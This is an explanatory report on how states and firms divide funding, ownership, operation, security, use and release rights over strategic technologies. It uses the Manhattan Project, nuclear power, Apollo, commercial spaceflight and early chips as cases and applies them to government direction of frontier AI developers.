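# Public-private arrangements for security-relevant technology and government direction of frontier AI

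## What is a public-private arrangement for a strategic technology?

A public-private arrangement for a strategic technology is a division of work and authority between a state and the firms that build something the state considers vital to its security. Such arrangements have produced ammunition, reactors, rockets, computer chips and vaccines. Many of these are dual-use technologies, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. In the past few years, governments have begun to treat frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, as a strategic technology too.

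Such arrangements are old, and some are very large. The US Army's Watervliet Arsenal, where government employees make gun barrels, dates from 1813. The federal government spent almost $19 billion in fiscal year 2015 on 22 contracts for running Department of Energy sites, according to *Actions Needed to Strengthen Acquisition Planning for Management and Operating Contracts* (2016), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. This type of contract goes back to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

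### Six decision rights

It is tempting to ask simply whether a technology is in public or private hands. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay of June 2026, argues that the word "nationalisation" hides the more precise questions of who holds the technology, who may have access to it, who may release it and who has the last word. Six decision rights cover the ground:

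- Funding: who pays, and who bears the loss if costs overrun.
- Ownership: who holds title to the plant, the equipment and the results.
- Operation: who hires the staff and runs the daily work.
- Security: who sets the rules for guarding sites, people and secrets, and checks that everyone keeps them.
- Use: who decides for which purposes people may employ the technology.
- Release: who decides whether, when and to whom the technology goes out, by sale, publication or export.

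The state or a firm can hold each of the six rights, largely independently of who holds the other five. The Army owns both Watervliet and the Lake City ammunition plant in Missouri, but a private manufacturer, Olin Winchester, has operated Lake City since 2019. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) reports about 1,890 contractor staff there, overseen by one military officer and 33 civil servants. Ownership can also pass to a firm. *Rethinking Governance of the Army's Arsenals and Ammunition Plants*, a RAND study by Hix, Pint and colleagues (2003), considered selling ammunition plants to manufacturers that would promise the Army to keep a specific capability for a set number of years.

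At the US national laboratories, the government imposes the security controls and a contractor runs daily operations. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) describes a funding arrangement in which the government would hold small, non-voting stakes in AI firms, giving the public a financial claim on them.

Two disputes in 2026 show how the last two rights can be contested separately from ownership. Anthropic, a US AI developer, had supplied its model Claude for classified government work but refused two uses, mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War, as the US administration now calls the Department of Defense, objected. The dispute was over who sets the limits on Claude's use. Then the government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, another Anthropic model, which the company had already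 judged ready for release. Anthropic still owned the model but lost, for a time, the decision about access to it.

The rights are not perfectly independent, though. Oliver Hart and other economists showed why in the 1980s, in work summarised in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016). No contract can foresee every situation, so where the parties cannot specify in advance what each must do, they have to specify who decides when they disagree. Whoever holds that right has more bargaining power, and by default it usually belongs to the owner. A firm that has signed over rights to security and use to the state, but still owns the technology, therefore keeps by default the right to decide matters the contract does not cover.

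### The main forms

In a state arsenal, the government pays for the plant, owns it and staffs it with its own employees. In a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) plant, the government owns the plant but a firm or university runs it. Each of the Army's five GOCO ammunition plants operates under two contracts, one setting the terms for operating and maintaining the facility and the other setting the terms for supplying ammunition to the military.

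More often the state buys from a firm that has its own premises. The central question is then who pays when the work costs more than expected. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *16.101 General* (2025), part of the US government's purchasing rules, puts two contract types at the ends of a range. Under a firm-fixed-price contract the contractor has full responsibility for its costs and takes the resulting profit or loss. Under cost-plus-fixed-fee the state reimburses the allowable costs and adds a fee that both sides negotiated beforehand. Incentive contracts lie in between. A simple formula covers the whole range:

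profit = F + s × (T − C)

F is the agreed fee, T the target cost, C the actual cost, and s the firm's share of any saving or overrun. Suppose the target is $100 million, the fee $8 million and the actual cost $120 million. Under a cost-plus contract (s = 0), the firm earns its $8 million fee and the state pays $128 million. Under a fixed-price contract (s = 1), the firm loses $12 million and the state pays $108 million. With s = 0.3, the firm earns $2 million and the state pays $122 million.

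US policy now strongly favours fixed-price contracts. An April executive order, *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (White House, 2026), makes them the default and requires agency heads to approve large contracts of other kinds. The order exempts research and development from that approval, which is sensible because nobody can set a reasonable fixed price for something that has not yet been made. The guidance that followed, *Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402* (Rhodes, Tenaglia and colleagues, 2026), allows cost reimbursement where an agency cannot define its requirements well enough for a fixed price.

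In other arrangements, firms depend less on state funding. In a research consortium, several firms pool research that all of them need, often with public money, but continue to sell competing products. Licensed private firms fund themselves and own their plants but need the state's permission to operate or sell, as operators of private nuclear power stations do. Under supervised self-regulation, an industry writes and enforces its own rules while a public body monitors it and can intervene.

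Three further terms describe changes in the relationship between a government and a firm. State shareholding means the government owns part of a firm, as the US government now does with the chipmaker Intel. Nationalisation transfers the firm or its assets to state ownership. Soft nationalisation is growing state control over firms that stay privately owned, through many separate measures such as reporting duties, security requirements and purchasing terms. Some analysts think this is the likely path for AI. Soft nationalisation is hard to date because it has no founding document or fixed end point.

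The table shows who usually holds each right; individual contracts depart from it, sometimes a long way.

| Form | Funding | Ownership | Operation | Security | Use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State arsenal | State | State | State | State | State | State |
| Government-owned, contractor-operated | State | State | Firm or university | State sets rules, contractor applies them | State | State |
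| Cost-plus contract | State, overruns included | Firm owns its plant; contract assigns the results | Firm | Firm, under contract terms | State, for what it buys | As the contract provides |
| Fixed-price contract | State pays the price, firm bears overruns | Firm, until delivery | Firm | Firm, under contract terms | State, for what it buys | Firm, unless the contract restricts other sales |
| Research consortium | Members, often with the state | Members, with shared results | Joint staff or members | Members | Each member | Consortium rules |
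| Licensed private industry | Firm | Firm | Firm | Firm, to state standards | Firm, within the licence | State permits, firm decides |
| Supervised self-regulation | Firm | Firm | Firm | Firm, to industry rules | Firm, within industry rules | Firm, after agreed checks |
| State shareholding | Firm, sometimes with state money | Shared | Firm | Firm | Firm, unless the state's shares carry votes | Firm, unless the state's shares carry votes |
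| Nationalisation | State | State | State, or a manager it appoints | State | State | State |
| Soft nationalisation | Mostly firm | Firm | Firm | Shifting to the state | Contested | Contested |

### Why states use firms, and why firms agree

States use private firms partly for their skill. The DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, the Department of Energy's own account of how it runs its laboratories, explains that the wartime model served to recruit leading scientific and technical talent. Congress kept the model in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 to gain "the full advantage of the skill and experience of American industry". States also use firms for speed, because a company that already has engineers, suppliers and managers can start sooner than an agency that must first hire them. The United States came out of the Second World War with 86 ammunition plants after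 a mobilisation of this kind.

Private owners can also raise capital by borrowing or selling shares. Hix and colleagues found that the Army had to fund investment in its own plants from the same budget as current spending, and tended to put current spending first, so the equipment grew old and expensive to run. Their verdict needs some caution, because the Army had folded the study into a wider review meant to find facilities it could shed. Part of the high cost also had nothing to do with ownership: work on the arsenals' main products had fallen below a tenth of its peak, which would make any factory expensive.

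Firms accept the state's terms partly for the money, and a cost-plus contract is attractive because the customer carries the risk. Protection from liability can matter as much. Few companies would insure themselves against a nuclear accident, and in the United States the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what a reactor operator can owe after one. Firms also want market access. The Cairo Review points out that AI developers need government help with chips, electricity, building permits and entry to foreign markets. Kalash adds that firms also have a defensive motive, because a small public stake may cost them less than punitive regulation or a forced break-up later.

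### Hidden knowledge and hold-up

Two problems recur in nearly all these forms. The first is that the firm knows more than the state about its own costs and the quality of its work. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Market power and regulation* (2014) describes a partial remedy that the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole found in 1986. The state offers the firm a menu of contracts, and the firm's choice reveals what it knows.

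Suppose the state offers a firm either its costs plus $2 million or a flat $100 million. A firm that cannot do the job for less than $110 million takes the first offer, because it would lose money on the second, and the state pays it $112 million. A firm that could, with some effort, cut its costs to $90 million takes the flat price and earns $10 million. A single flat price that both firms would accept would have to be at least $110 million, which would give the efficient firm a profit of at least $20 million.

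The remedy weakens when the parties work under a series of short contracts. A firm that does well under one contract can expect less generous terms in the next, so it has reason to hold back (economists call this the ratchet effect). Supervision can also fail, because the public authority that watches the firm knows more than the government above it and may collude with the firm to hide what they know. The authority may then end up acting as the firm's advocate.

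Quality is harder still, because much of it is difficult to describe in a contract. Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued in 1997 that private contractors typically have too strong an incentive to cut costs at the expense of quality that the contract doesn't cover. They had prisons in mind, but security looks similar. A firm paid a fixed price saves money by skipping any precaution the contract doesn't specify, and the customer may not notice until something leaks.

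The other problem is hold-up, which Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) argued can arise after one party makes an investment that is worth much more inside the relationship than outside it. If a firm builds a $50 million shell factory and the army is its only possible customer, the army can then offer a price that barely covers wages and steel. The firm will accept, because an idle factory earns nothing. A sensible firm foresees this and does not build the factory. When an army has closed its own plants and depends on a single supplier, the supplier can raise prices or let quality slip. State ownership does not remove the problem. Soviet arms factories used the same power over the Soviet army, chiefly by delivering poor goods.

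One answer is the government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) form. Because the state owns the specialised plant, the contractor has little to lose in it and the state can replace the contractor. In practice, the state may keep the same operator for a long time. Stanford University has held the contract for the SLAC accelerator laboratory since 1962, and the Department of Energy did not put it out to competition for decades. A long-serving operator acquires knowledge that the state does not gain by owning the plant.

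### Frontier AI

A frontier developer is a firm that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best-known American ones, and China has strong rivals. Training adjusts a vast set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without repeating the training. Training needs computing clusters, which are data centres full of specialised chips working together. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard counts only three or four private organisations able to produce state-of-the-art models and likens them to heavy industry because of their land, buildings, grid capacity and gas turbines. The comparison fits the clusters, which are too large to hide or carry off, but not the weights, which are files that can be copied.

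Frontier AI models became a security matter mainly because of what they can do in computing and biology. A model that finds unknown flaws in software helps both engineers who want to repair them and attackers who want to exploit them. Anthropic said that its model Mythos outdid humans at some of these tasks, and at first gave it only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. By June 2026, the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, was reportedly using it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. In biology, the worry is that a model could let less expert people engineer dangerous organisms, and OpenAI's internal safety rules call for stronger controls once a model reaches a set level of biological or chemical capability. A developer that withholds a model on such grounds concedes that somebody must be able to hold a model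 back, but that could be a firm, a regulator or a ministry. The Cairo Review therefore goes too far when it concludes that such a developer has already conceded the central premise behind state control.

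## How did the United States share the atomic bomb project with private firms?

The US government paid for the atomic bomb and owned nearly all the plants that made it, but private firms and universities built and ran most of them. The work began as university research under civilian science committees. In 1942 the scientific leaders handed it to the Army, partly because they thought the Army could best keep it secret in wartime. According to the National Park Service, the Manhattan Project officially began on 13 August 1942. General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers took command the following month.

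Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* likens Groves's organisation, the Manhattan Engineer District, to a large construction company. The District bought sites, awarded contracts, hired staff, built housing and kept accounts. It also had powers that no construction company has. According to the National Park Service, the government used its war powers to take the land at Hanford, in Washington State, in early 1943, and about 1,500 residents received small payments and 30 to 90 days to leave.

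A bomb needed either uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that is very hard to separate from the common form, or plutonium, which has to be made in a reactor. Nobody knew in 1942 which production method would work, so the Army paid for several at once. It had three uranium plants built at Oak Ridge, Tennessee (K-25, Y-12 and S-50), each using a different process, and plutonium reactors built at Hanford. A laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs.

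### The contracts

Groves wanted DuPont, a chemical company with long experience building explosives plants, to take on plutonium production. DuPont hesitated, and its engineers spent a week reviewing the research. According to the Department of Energy's *DuPont Company*, they concluded that regular production in 1945 was possible only on the most favourable assumptions, and that the odds were poor. DuPont still accepted a letter of intent on 1 December 1942. A cost-plus-fixed-fee contract later replaced the letter.

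DuPont worked on the atomic bomb project for a fee of one dollar. Critics had called the company a "merchant of death" after the First World War, and its leaders refused to profit from the Second. Groves later wrote that the dollar was included for purely legal reasons, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial*. DuPont gave all patent rights to the government, which in return covered the company against any loss or liability. DuPont also wanted written proof that the United States had accepted the unusual hazards of the work, so President Roosevelt initialled a letter to that effect and the company received a copy.

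DuPont gave up profit and patents but insisted on complete control of the work. It designed, built and operated the Hanford reactors. The university scientists in Chicago who had developed the process took a subordinate role, with some resentment at first. Groves liked the arrangement because he did not have to coordinate a joint venture between professors and industrial engineers.

The other operators accepted more ordinary terms. Union Carbide ran K-25 and Tennessee Eastman, a Kodak subsidiary, ran Y-12. Both were paid their costs plus a fixed fee. Tennessee Eastman had at first declined because it couldn't spare enough people. Its fee started at $22,500 a month and rose with the number of separation units it operated. The University of California held the contract for Los Alamos and was reimbursed for its costs. The government covered costs under all these contracts, including DuPont's,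 so it already bore ordinary losses. DuPont's special indemnity therefore mattered mainly for extraordinary losses, such as claims after a radiation accident.

A firm probably could not have accepted a fixed price. One construction contract for the Y-12 plant was estimated at $66 million, and a supplement raised that to $150 million as the Army added buildings, according to the Department of Energy (2012). By the end of 1945 the plant had cost about $301 million, excluding operating costs.

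Officials watched patents as closely as money. Under an earlier type of contract, a firm could keep the rights to its inventions and license them to the government. A presidential directive ended this, according to *General Patents*, a volume of the Army's own history of the project. New contracts contained a short clause assigning the rights to the government, and officials began renegotiating the old ones. Government ownership meant that no contractor could later charge the government for using an invention or stop it from doing so. By January 1947 the project's patent office had recorded 5,600 inventions and filed about 1,250 applications, which secrecy orders could keep from publication.

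DuPont left as soon as it could. In September 1945 it asked Groves to find a replacement at Hanford. It refused a personal appeal from the Secretary of War to stay beyond October 1946, and General Electric took over.

The government could make that handover because it owned the reactors, but ownership did not give it the skill to build new ones. In 1950 it asked DuPont to build the next generation of reactors, at Savannah River in South Carolina. DuPont agreed on the condition that it would have full responsibility for design and construction and that President Truman would confirm in a letter that national security required it. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that the fee was again one dollar.

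### Where the money and people went

In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) puts spending through the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion, or about $30 billion in 2012 dollars. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the same total, citing the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson. Total spending reached $2.19 billion by the end of 1946.

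| Site or item | Spending to end of 1945 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | $1,188 million | 63% |
| of which K-25 | $512 million | 27% |
| of which Y-12 | $478 million | 25% |
| Hanford | $390 million | 21% |
| Raw materials | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research, overhead and heavy water | $134 million | 7% |

Los Alamos, the most famous site, received 4% of the project's spending. About 73% of all spending went to plant rather than operations. Wellerstein concludes that the bomb was arguably more an industrial production project than a scientific research project. The figures support his conclusion and explain why the Army could not have relied on university laboratories alone.

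Employment on the Manhattan Project peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, according to a once-secret personnel report used in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). Many more people worked on it over time. Contractors made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, partly because construction workers kept leaving. At Hanford, a fifth of them left in an average month. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945, though this figure is rougher than the peak because he had to assume an average turnover rate for all the sites.

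### How compartmentalisation worked

Groves used compartmentalisation, along with guards and fences, to keep the project secret among half a million people. Compartmentalisation means dividing information so that each person knows only a part. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes the system in detail.

Workers could receive classified information only if they needed it for their jobs, and only as much as the job required. Supervisors then divided employees into small teams, each working on its own phase, and forbade them to inspect or discuss other teams' work. Most workers did not know what their plant made. Officials gave some workers at Y-12 a plausible but false explanation of the process.

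The Army applied the same idea to plant blueprints, splitting them up so that no single person could infer the plant's purpose. Suppliers also had to make and assemble each piece of equipment in different places, and plant managers split their orders for raw materials among several sellers.

Sites needed a written agreement to exchange information. In June 1943 Groves settled the terms for Chicago and Los Alamos with the physicists who led the two laboratories, Arthur Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer. The laboratories could share only data that would help the work at both. The agreement named the people who could exchange it and excluded certain subjects, including production reactors, weapons and timetables. To discuss the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago and talk in person. Anything outside the agreement needed permission from Groves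 or his district engineer.

Private contractors had to enforce these rules on their own staff. Army inspectors checked firms' document storage, recruitment, correspondence and even the statements they filed when issuing shares. When a contract ended, the firm had to return its classified material or show that it could protect it.

Even Congress knew very little about the project. The money came out of a general Army engineering budget until early 1944, when officials expected the project to need at least $600 million for the next fiscal year. The Secretary of War then briefed a few party leaders, who got the money approved without telling other members what it was for. In February 1945, Representative Albert Engel of Michigan threatened to object to the funds unless he could see the sites. He backed down in return for a promised visit, and in May he and four colleagues toured Oak Ridge.

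### What secrecy cost

The scientists disliked compartmentalisation, and some thought it badly delayed the bomb. Leo Szilard, a physicist in Chicago, told Congress after the war that it had kept people from realising that they could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs. Without it, he said, "We could have had it eighteen months earlier." Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month, saying that the policy made people do a very hard job with "three hands tied behind your back". Compton asked as early as December 1942 for more people who could know about work in different compartments.

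Groves held the opposite view. He thought compartmentalisation improved efficiency because it made people "stick to their knitting".

Neither claim is easy to test, and both men were defending positions they had held throughout the war. Szilard's figure of eighteen months is a guess about a project that never took place. Still, people with quite different loyalties made the same complaint, including Groves's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, who worried that the rules for Chicago and Los Alamos were too strict. James Franck, another Chicago physicist, probably gave the fairest verdict in September 1945. He accepted that the officers had to be unrelenting but thought the policy had wasted talent and time.

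Groves relaxed security when it threatened to slow the work. Oppenheimer had given money to Communist-supported causes, and several people close to him had been Communist Party members. An Army counterintelligence officer recommended keeping him under control, or even replacing him. In July 1943 Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance "without delay" because he considered him essential.

### How Soviet spies got through

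The District's investigators handled more than 1,500 cases of leaked information and about 100 of suspected espionage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*. Most of the leaks were loose talk, and the investigators found no German spies.

The Soviet Union did the serious spying. Communist sympathisers at the University of California's Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley passed information to party members, who gave it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. Investigators identified the sympathisers in 1943, and the laboratory dismissed them. Less than a year later, another scientist there was caught passing on details of reactor work. In Chicago, a Soviet agent who was a trained engineer obtained considerable technical information before the FBI discovered him in April 1944.

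These successes misled the project's leaders. Aftergood (2014) found a page of the District's internal history, written in 1944, claiming that prompt action had prevented any substantial loss of information. The Soviet Union soon obtained such information from Los Alamos. David Greenglass, an Army sergeant, supplied classified data through his relatives. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come with the British team, handed over a substantial part of the technical knowledge of the bomb. The project's agents learned of espionage at Los Alamos only in the late summer of 1945, and the British did not arrest Fuchs until early 1950.

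Compartmentalisation limits what an ordinary employee can betray, but it does much less against someone whose job requires the central secret, and Fuchs worked on the design of the plutonium bomb itself. Oppenheimer had also secured fairly free discussion among the scientists inside Los Alamos, because they could not have solved the design problems without it. Fuchs had his clearance from the British, and the Americans relied on their word. A stricter system might have kept him out, but it would also have turned away many of the refugees and former radicals the laboratory depended on.

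### The state monopoly of 1946

In 1945 Congress began to debate what should replace the wartime contracts and war powers that governed atomic energy. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in early 1946, while senators were still drafting the Atomic Energy Act, and strengthened the case for strict secrecy. Truman signed the Act on 1 August 1946. A new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over from the Army on 1 January 1947.

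The Act made the Commission the sole owner of fissile material (uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and of the plants that produced it in quantity. A private company could not own a reactor of any practical size or the fuel to run one. No one could patent an invention useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons.

The Act also created a new kind of secret, "restricted data". It covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power, unless the Commission decided that publication would do no harm. Unlike ordinary government secrets, which an official must classify, restricted data is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it or writes it down, even if that person works for a private firm and has never seen a government document. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The maximum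 penalty for passing it on with intent to harm the United States was death.

The Atomic Energy Commission ran few of its plants itself. It hired companies and universities to run them, as the Army had done, and *Economy in Government Contracting*, an article from the 1960s, describes contracts as the core of the Commission's method. By then DuPont ran Savannah River, Union Carbide ran Oak Ridge, and the University of California ran both weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and the newer one at Livermore. The university remained the sole operator of Los Alamos until 2006, when a company it had formed with Bechtel and two other firms took over.

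### Why Congress loosened the monopoly

The monopoly was based on the hope that the United States could keep the secret. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and Britain followed in 1952. By 1953 Britain was building a nuclear power station, and American officials feared losing foreign customers and influence to other suppliers. That December, President Eisenhower proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology with other countries, but the 1946 Act largely prevented such sharing.

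There were also domestic reasons. Electricity companies and equipment makers wanted to enter the business, but the law denied them the reactors, the fuel and much of the data. Eisenhower's Republican Party preferred private power companies to federal ones and hoped that private investment would reduce the burden on taxpayers. Opponents objected that the public had already paid for the research and that a few large companies would now collect the profits.

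The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private firms build, own and operate reactors under a licence from the Atomic Energy Commission. Firms could also apply for access to restricted data and hold patents on civilian inventions. The government owned the fuel and leased it to them until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964. The Act also made the Commission responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. Congress did not separate these conflicting jobs until 1974.

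Licences alone were not enough to get firms to build reactors. An accident could cost more than any power company was worth, and insurers together would cover only $60 million per reactor. A 1957 study for the Commission estimated that the worst accident it considered might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage.

Congress responded the same year with the Price-Anderson Act. The act required the operator to buy the $60 million of private insurance, committed the government to pay up to $500 million more, and capped total liability at $560 million. After a $100 million accident, the insurers would pay $60 million and the government $40 million. After a $1 billion accident, the victims would have $440 million in uncompensated losses unless Congress voted them more.

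DuPont had obtained a similar promise in 1942 in a letter that the president initialled, and now the law gave one to every licensed operator. Supporters argued that no private industry would exist without this promise, which was plausible, since manufacturers had said they would otherwise stop work. Critics saw it as a subsidy that left victims with the largest risks. A cap also gives owners less financial reason to be careful, so safety depends more on government inspectors and, since an accident in 1979, on the operators' own safety body.

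### Which decision rights moved

By 1957 weapons and civilian power had separate arrangements, so they need separate columns.

| Right | 1944 | 1947 | 1957, weapons | 1957, licensed civilian power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | State | State | State | Mostly firm, with state help |
| Ownership | State | State, by statutory monopoly | State | Firm owns the reactor, state owns the fuel |
| Operation | Firms and universities | Firms and universities | Firms and universities | Firm |
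| Security | Army sets rules, contractors apply them | Commission sets rules, contractors apply them | Commission sets rules, contractors apply them | Commission sets rules, firm applies them |
| Use | President and Army | President, with the Commission | President, with the Commission and the military | Firm, within its licence |
| Release | Army | Commission, with secrecy as the default | Commission, with secrecy as the default | Firm sells power; state controls secret data and exports |

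Between 1944 and 1947, rights over the bomb moved mainly within the government, from soldiers to civilians. Contractors ran the plants under the Army and then under the Atomic Energy Commission, but they had no say over the weapon. Even the scientists who had conceived it had little. In July 1945, Leo Szilard and about 70 colleagues signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first been offered public terms of surrender, but it never reached him.

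Private firms took over funding, most ownership and ordinary commercial use only after 1954, and only for civilian power. The change was slow. The first large American nuclear power station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in December 1957. The Atomic Energy Commission owned its reactor, while a private utility, Duquesne Light, owned the turbines and ran the station.

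## How did governments direct space, chip and vaccine programmes through private firms?

The US government directed its Moon landings, early chip purchases and Covid-19 vaccine programme mainly through contracts. Officials decided what they wanted and firms made it. The firms' share of the money, ownership and risk varied widely between programmes.

### Apollo

In May 1961 President Kennedy challenged the country to land a man on the Moon by the end of the decade. NASA, the civilian space agency, set the design, and firms built the hardware under cost-plus contracts. NASA owned the rockets and spacecraft they delivered.

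Congress raised NASA's funding from $524 million in fiscal year 1960 to $3.67 billion in 1963, according to *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the spacecraft. Spending peaked in 1966 at $5.9 billion, or 4.41% of the federal budget, according to lovemoney's *What NASA really costs the US government and how that has changed* (2022). Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* puts the cost of the whole lunar effort, including the robotic missions and the Gemini flights that prepared for Apollo, at $28 billion, or $288 billion in 2019 dollars.

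Most of the people who worked on Apollo were employed by contractors. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* reports that contractor staff on the programme rose from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965, about three times the peak workforce of the Manhattan Project. NASA's own staff grew from 10,000 to 36,000 by 1966. The agency spent between 80 and 90% of its budget on contracts.

NASA divided work on the Saturn rockets among several prime contractors. Boeing, North American Aviation and Douglas each built a stage of the Moon rocket, and IBM supplied the instruments. More than 250 subcontractors worked under them, and development cost $9.3 billion, according to American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept*. NASA also kept enough of its own engineers to do design work and check the contractors' work. It needed them because a firm whose costs are reimbursed has little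 reason to report unnecessary spending.

Under cost-plus contracts, NASA had to pay when projects failed. After a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts in January 1967, North American redesigned the capsule largely at NASA's expense.

Apollo met its goal in July 1969, five months before its deadline, but did not produce an affordable way to reach the Moon. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* describes the spending as unsustainable. NASA's budget fell steeply after the mid-1960s, and the landings stopped in 1972. NASA was the only customer for Moon rockets, so production ended when it stopped paying for them.

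### Commercial cargo and crew

In 2005, NASA set aside a fixed $500 million to help firms develop transport to low Earth orbit, including cargo flights to the International Space Station. The programme, called Commercial Orbital Transportation Services, ran from 2006 to 2013, according to NASA's history of it. NASA specified the service it needed and left the design to the firms. They invested their own money, owned the vehicles and could sell flights to other customers.

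NASA paid a set sum each time a firm reached an agreed milestone, such as a design review or a test flight. A firm that missed its milestones received nothing more. In 2007 NASA ended its agreement with Rocketplane Kistler, an early partner that had failed to raise enough private money. NASA then used the unspent funds to bring in Orbital Sciences.

SpaceX developed its Falcon 9 rocket partly with money from NASA's cargo programme. In 2011 NASA used a cost model to estimate that the rocket would have cost $3.977 billion under its traditional approach and $1.695 billion under a more commercial one (Cowing 2011, *NASA Study*). NASA had spent only a few hundred million dollars on the Falcon 9 part of the programme (Zapata, *The Opportunity in Commercial Approaches for Future NASA Deep Space Exploration Elements*).

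These figures are weaker evidence for fixed prices than they look. The two estimates came from a model, and NASA staff revised its inputs after visiting SpaceX. NASA (2011) warned that the estimates omitted some costs of a real NASA project and took no account of the schedule. The few hundred million dollars covers only NASA's contribution, not the money SpaceX spent itself. The model compared two whole ways of working, so the contract's share of the difference is unknown. Still, for total spending to reach even the lower estimate, SpaceX would have had to put in more than a billion dollars of its own, which is unlikely for a young company. The saving was probably real, though its size is uncertain.

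NASA used fixed prices again for carrying astronauts. In September 2014 it awarded contracts worth up to $4.2 billion to Boeing and up to $2.6 billion to SpaceX for the same job. SpaceX first carried astronauts to the station in 2020. Boeing's capsule, Starliner, failed to reach the station on its first test flight in 2019 but succeeded on the next attempt despite thruster problems. On its first crewed flight, in 2024, thrusters failed again, and the two pilots came home in a SpaceX capsule. The Space Review estimates that Boeing lost $2 billion by exceeding the fixed price and reports that the company has considered leaving the commercial space market.

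The fixed price protected NASA from Boeing's overruns but didn't get it a second working spacecraft. NASA could still fly astronauts because it had also hired SpaceX. Both firms had fixed-price contracts, so the contract type doesn't explain why SpaceX succeeded and Boeing struggled. SpaceX had already flown a cargo version of its capsule, while Boeing was used to cost-plus work. *As NASA increasingly relies on commercial space, there are some troubling signs* reports that Boeing, Northrop Grumman and Lockheed Martin have in effect told NASA they will no longer bid for fixed-price contracts. It also reports that SpaceX's capsule has made nearly as many private flights as government ones, so SpaceX can spread its costs over customers other than NASA.

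Officials have drawn opposite lessons about how to price contracts. In 2022, NASA's administrator, Bill Nelson, called cost-plus contracts a "plague" just as the Department of Defense was giving up on fixed prices for development (Lofgren 2022, *NASA's administrator says cost-plus is a "plague"*). The Commercial Space Federation (2026), an industry association, complains that some agencies sign fixed-price contracts and then manage them like cost-plus ones. Its members have an interest in looser supervision, but the complaint makes economic sense, because a firm with a fixed price may have to cover the added cost when its customer keeps changing the requirements.

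Fixed prices therefore seem to suit work that the buyer can describe in advance and the firm can also sell to other customers, and a Moon rocket in 1961 met neither condition.

### The first market for chips

An integrated circuit, or chip, puts many electronic components on one small piece of material, usually silicon. At first the government was the only customer and many chips cost more than $100, according to Electronics World's *Integrated Circuit Industry* (1965). The government subsidised some development, but its purchases probably mattered more.

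FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018) credits two decisions with starting large-scale production of microchips. In 1962 NASA announced that the prototype of Apollo's guidance computer would use chips from Fairchild, a young Californian firm. Soon afterwards, the Air Force chose chips for its Minuteman II nuclear missile's guidance system. Both agencies took a considerable risk on a new technology.

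The government bought every chip shipped in 1962, but its share in 1968 was 37% by value, according to figures reproduced by History of Computer Communications. Its purchases rose from $4 million to $115 million over those years, while sales to other buyers rose from nothing to $197 million.

Some accounts exaggerate Apollo's share of early chip demand. FedTech repeats a claim that NASA was buying 60% of American chips by the mid-1960s, a figure that is probably too high, at least by value, unless NASA bought a great many chips for other projects. The Computer History Museum's *1962* lists 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each for the Apollo computer, or $4 million to $6 million in total. The industry shipped $41 million worth in 1964 alone, and by 1965 the Minuteman missile had overtaken Apollo as the largest single user.

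The firms owned their factories and could sell chips to anyone. The Pentagon protected itself against a supplier's failure with "second source" contracts, which required at least two firms to produce any chip it bought. Employ America points out that this rule also spread technology between firms. By 1964 Texas Instruments and Fairchild shared half the market, and more than twenty other firms competed for the rest. The economist David Mowery says federal research money also helped, partly by training many scientists and engineers.

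The government's influence over chipmakers lasted only while it was a big customer. Commercial chips began to outpace the government's own efforts in the 1980s, according to the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). Today the Pentagon's orders are too small to steer the industry. Even an increase from 10,000 to 100,000 units would be too small for modern chip development, according to the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024).

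### SEMATECH

Japanese firms took a growing share of the world chip market in the early 1980s, and the Pentagon worried about depending on foreign suppliers. In 1987 American chipmakers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, formed SEMATECH, a research consortium to improve manufacturing methods. It soon had 14 members. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, report that the Pentagon's research agency paid just under half of SEMATECH's budget of roughly $200 million a year.

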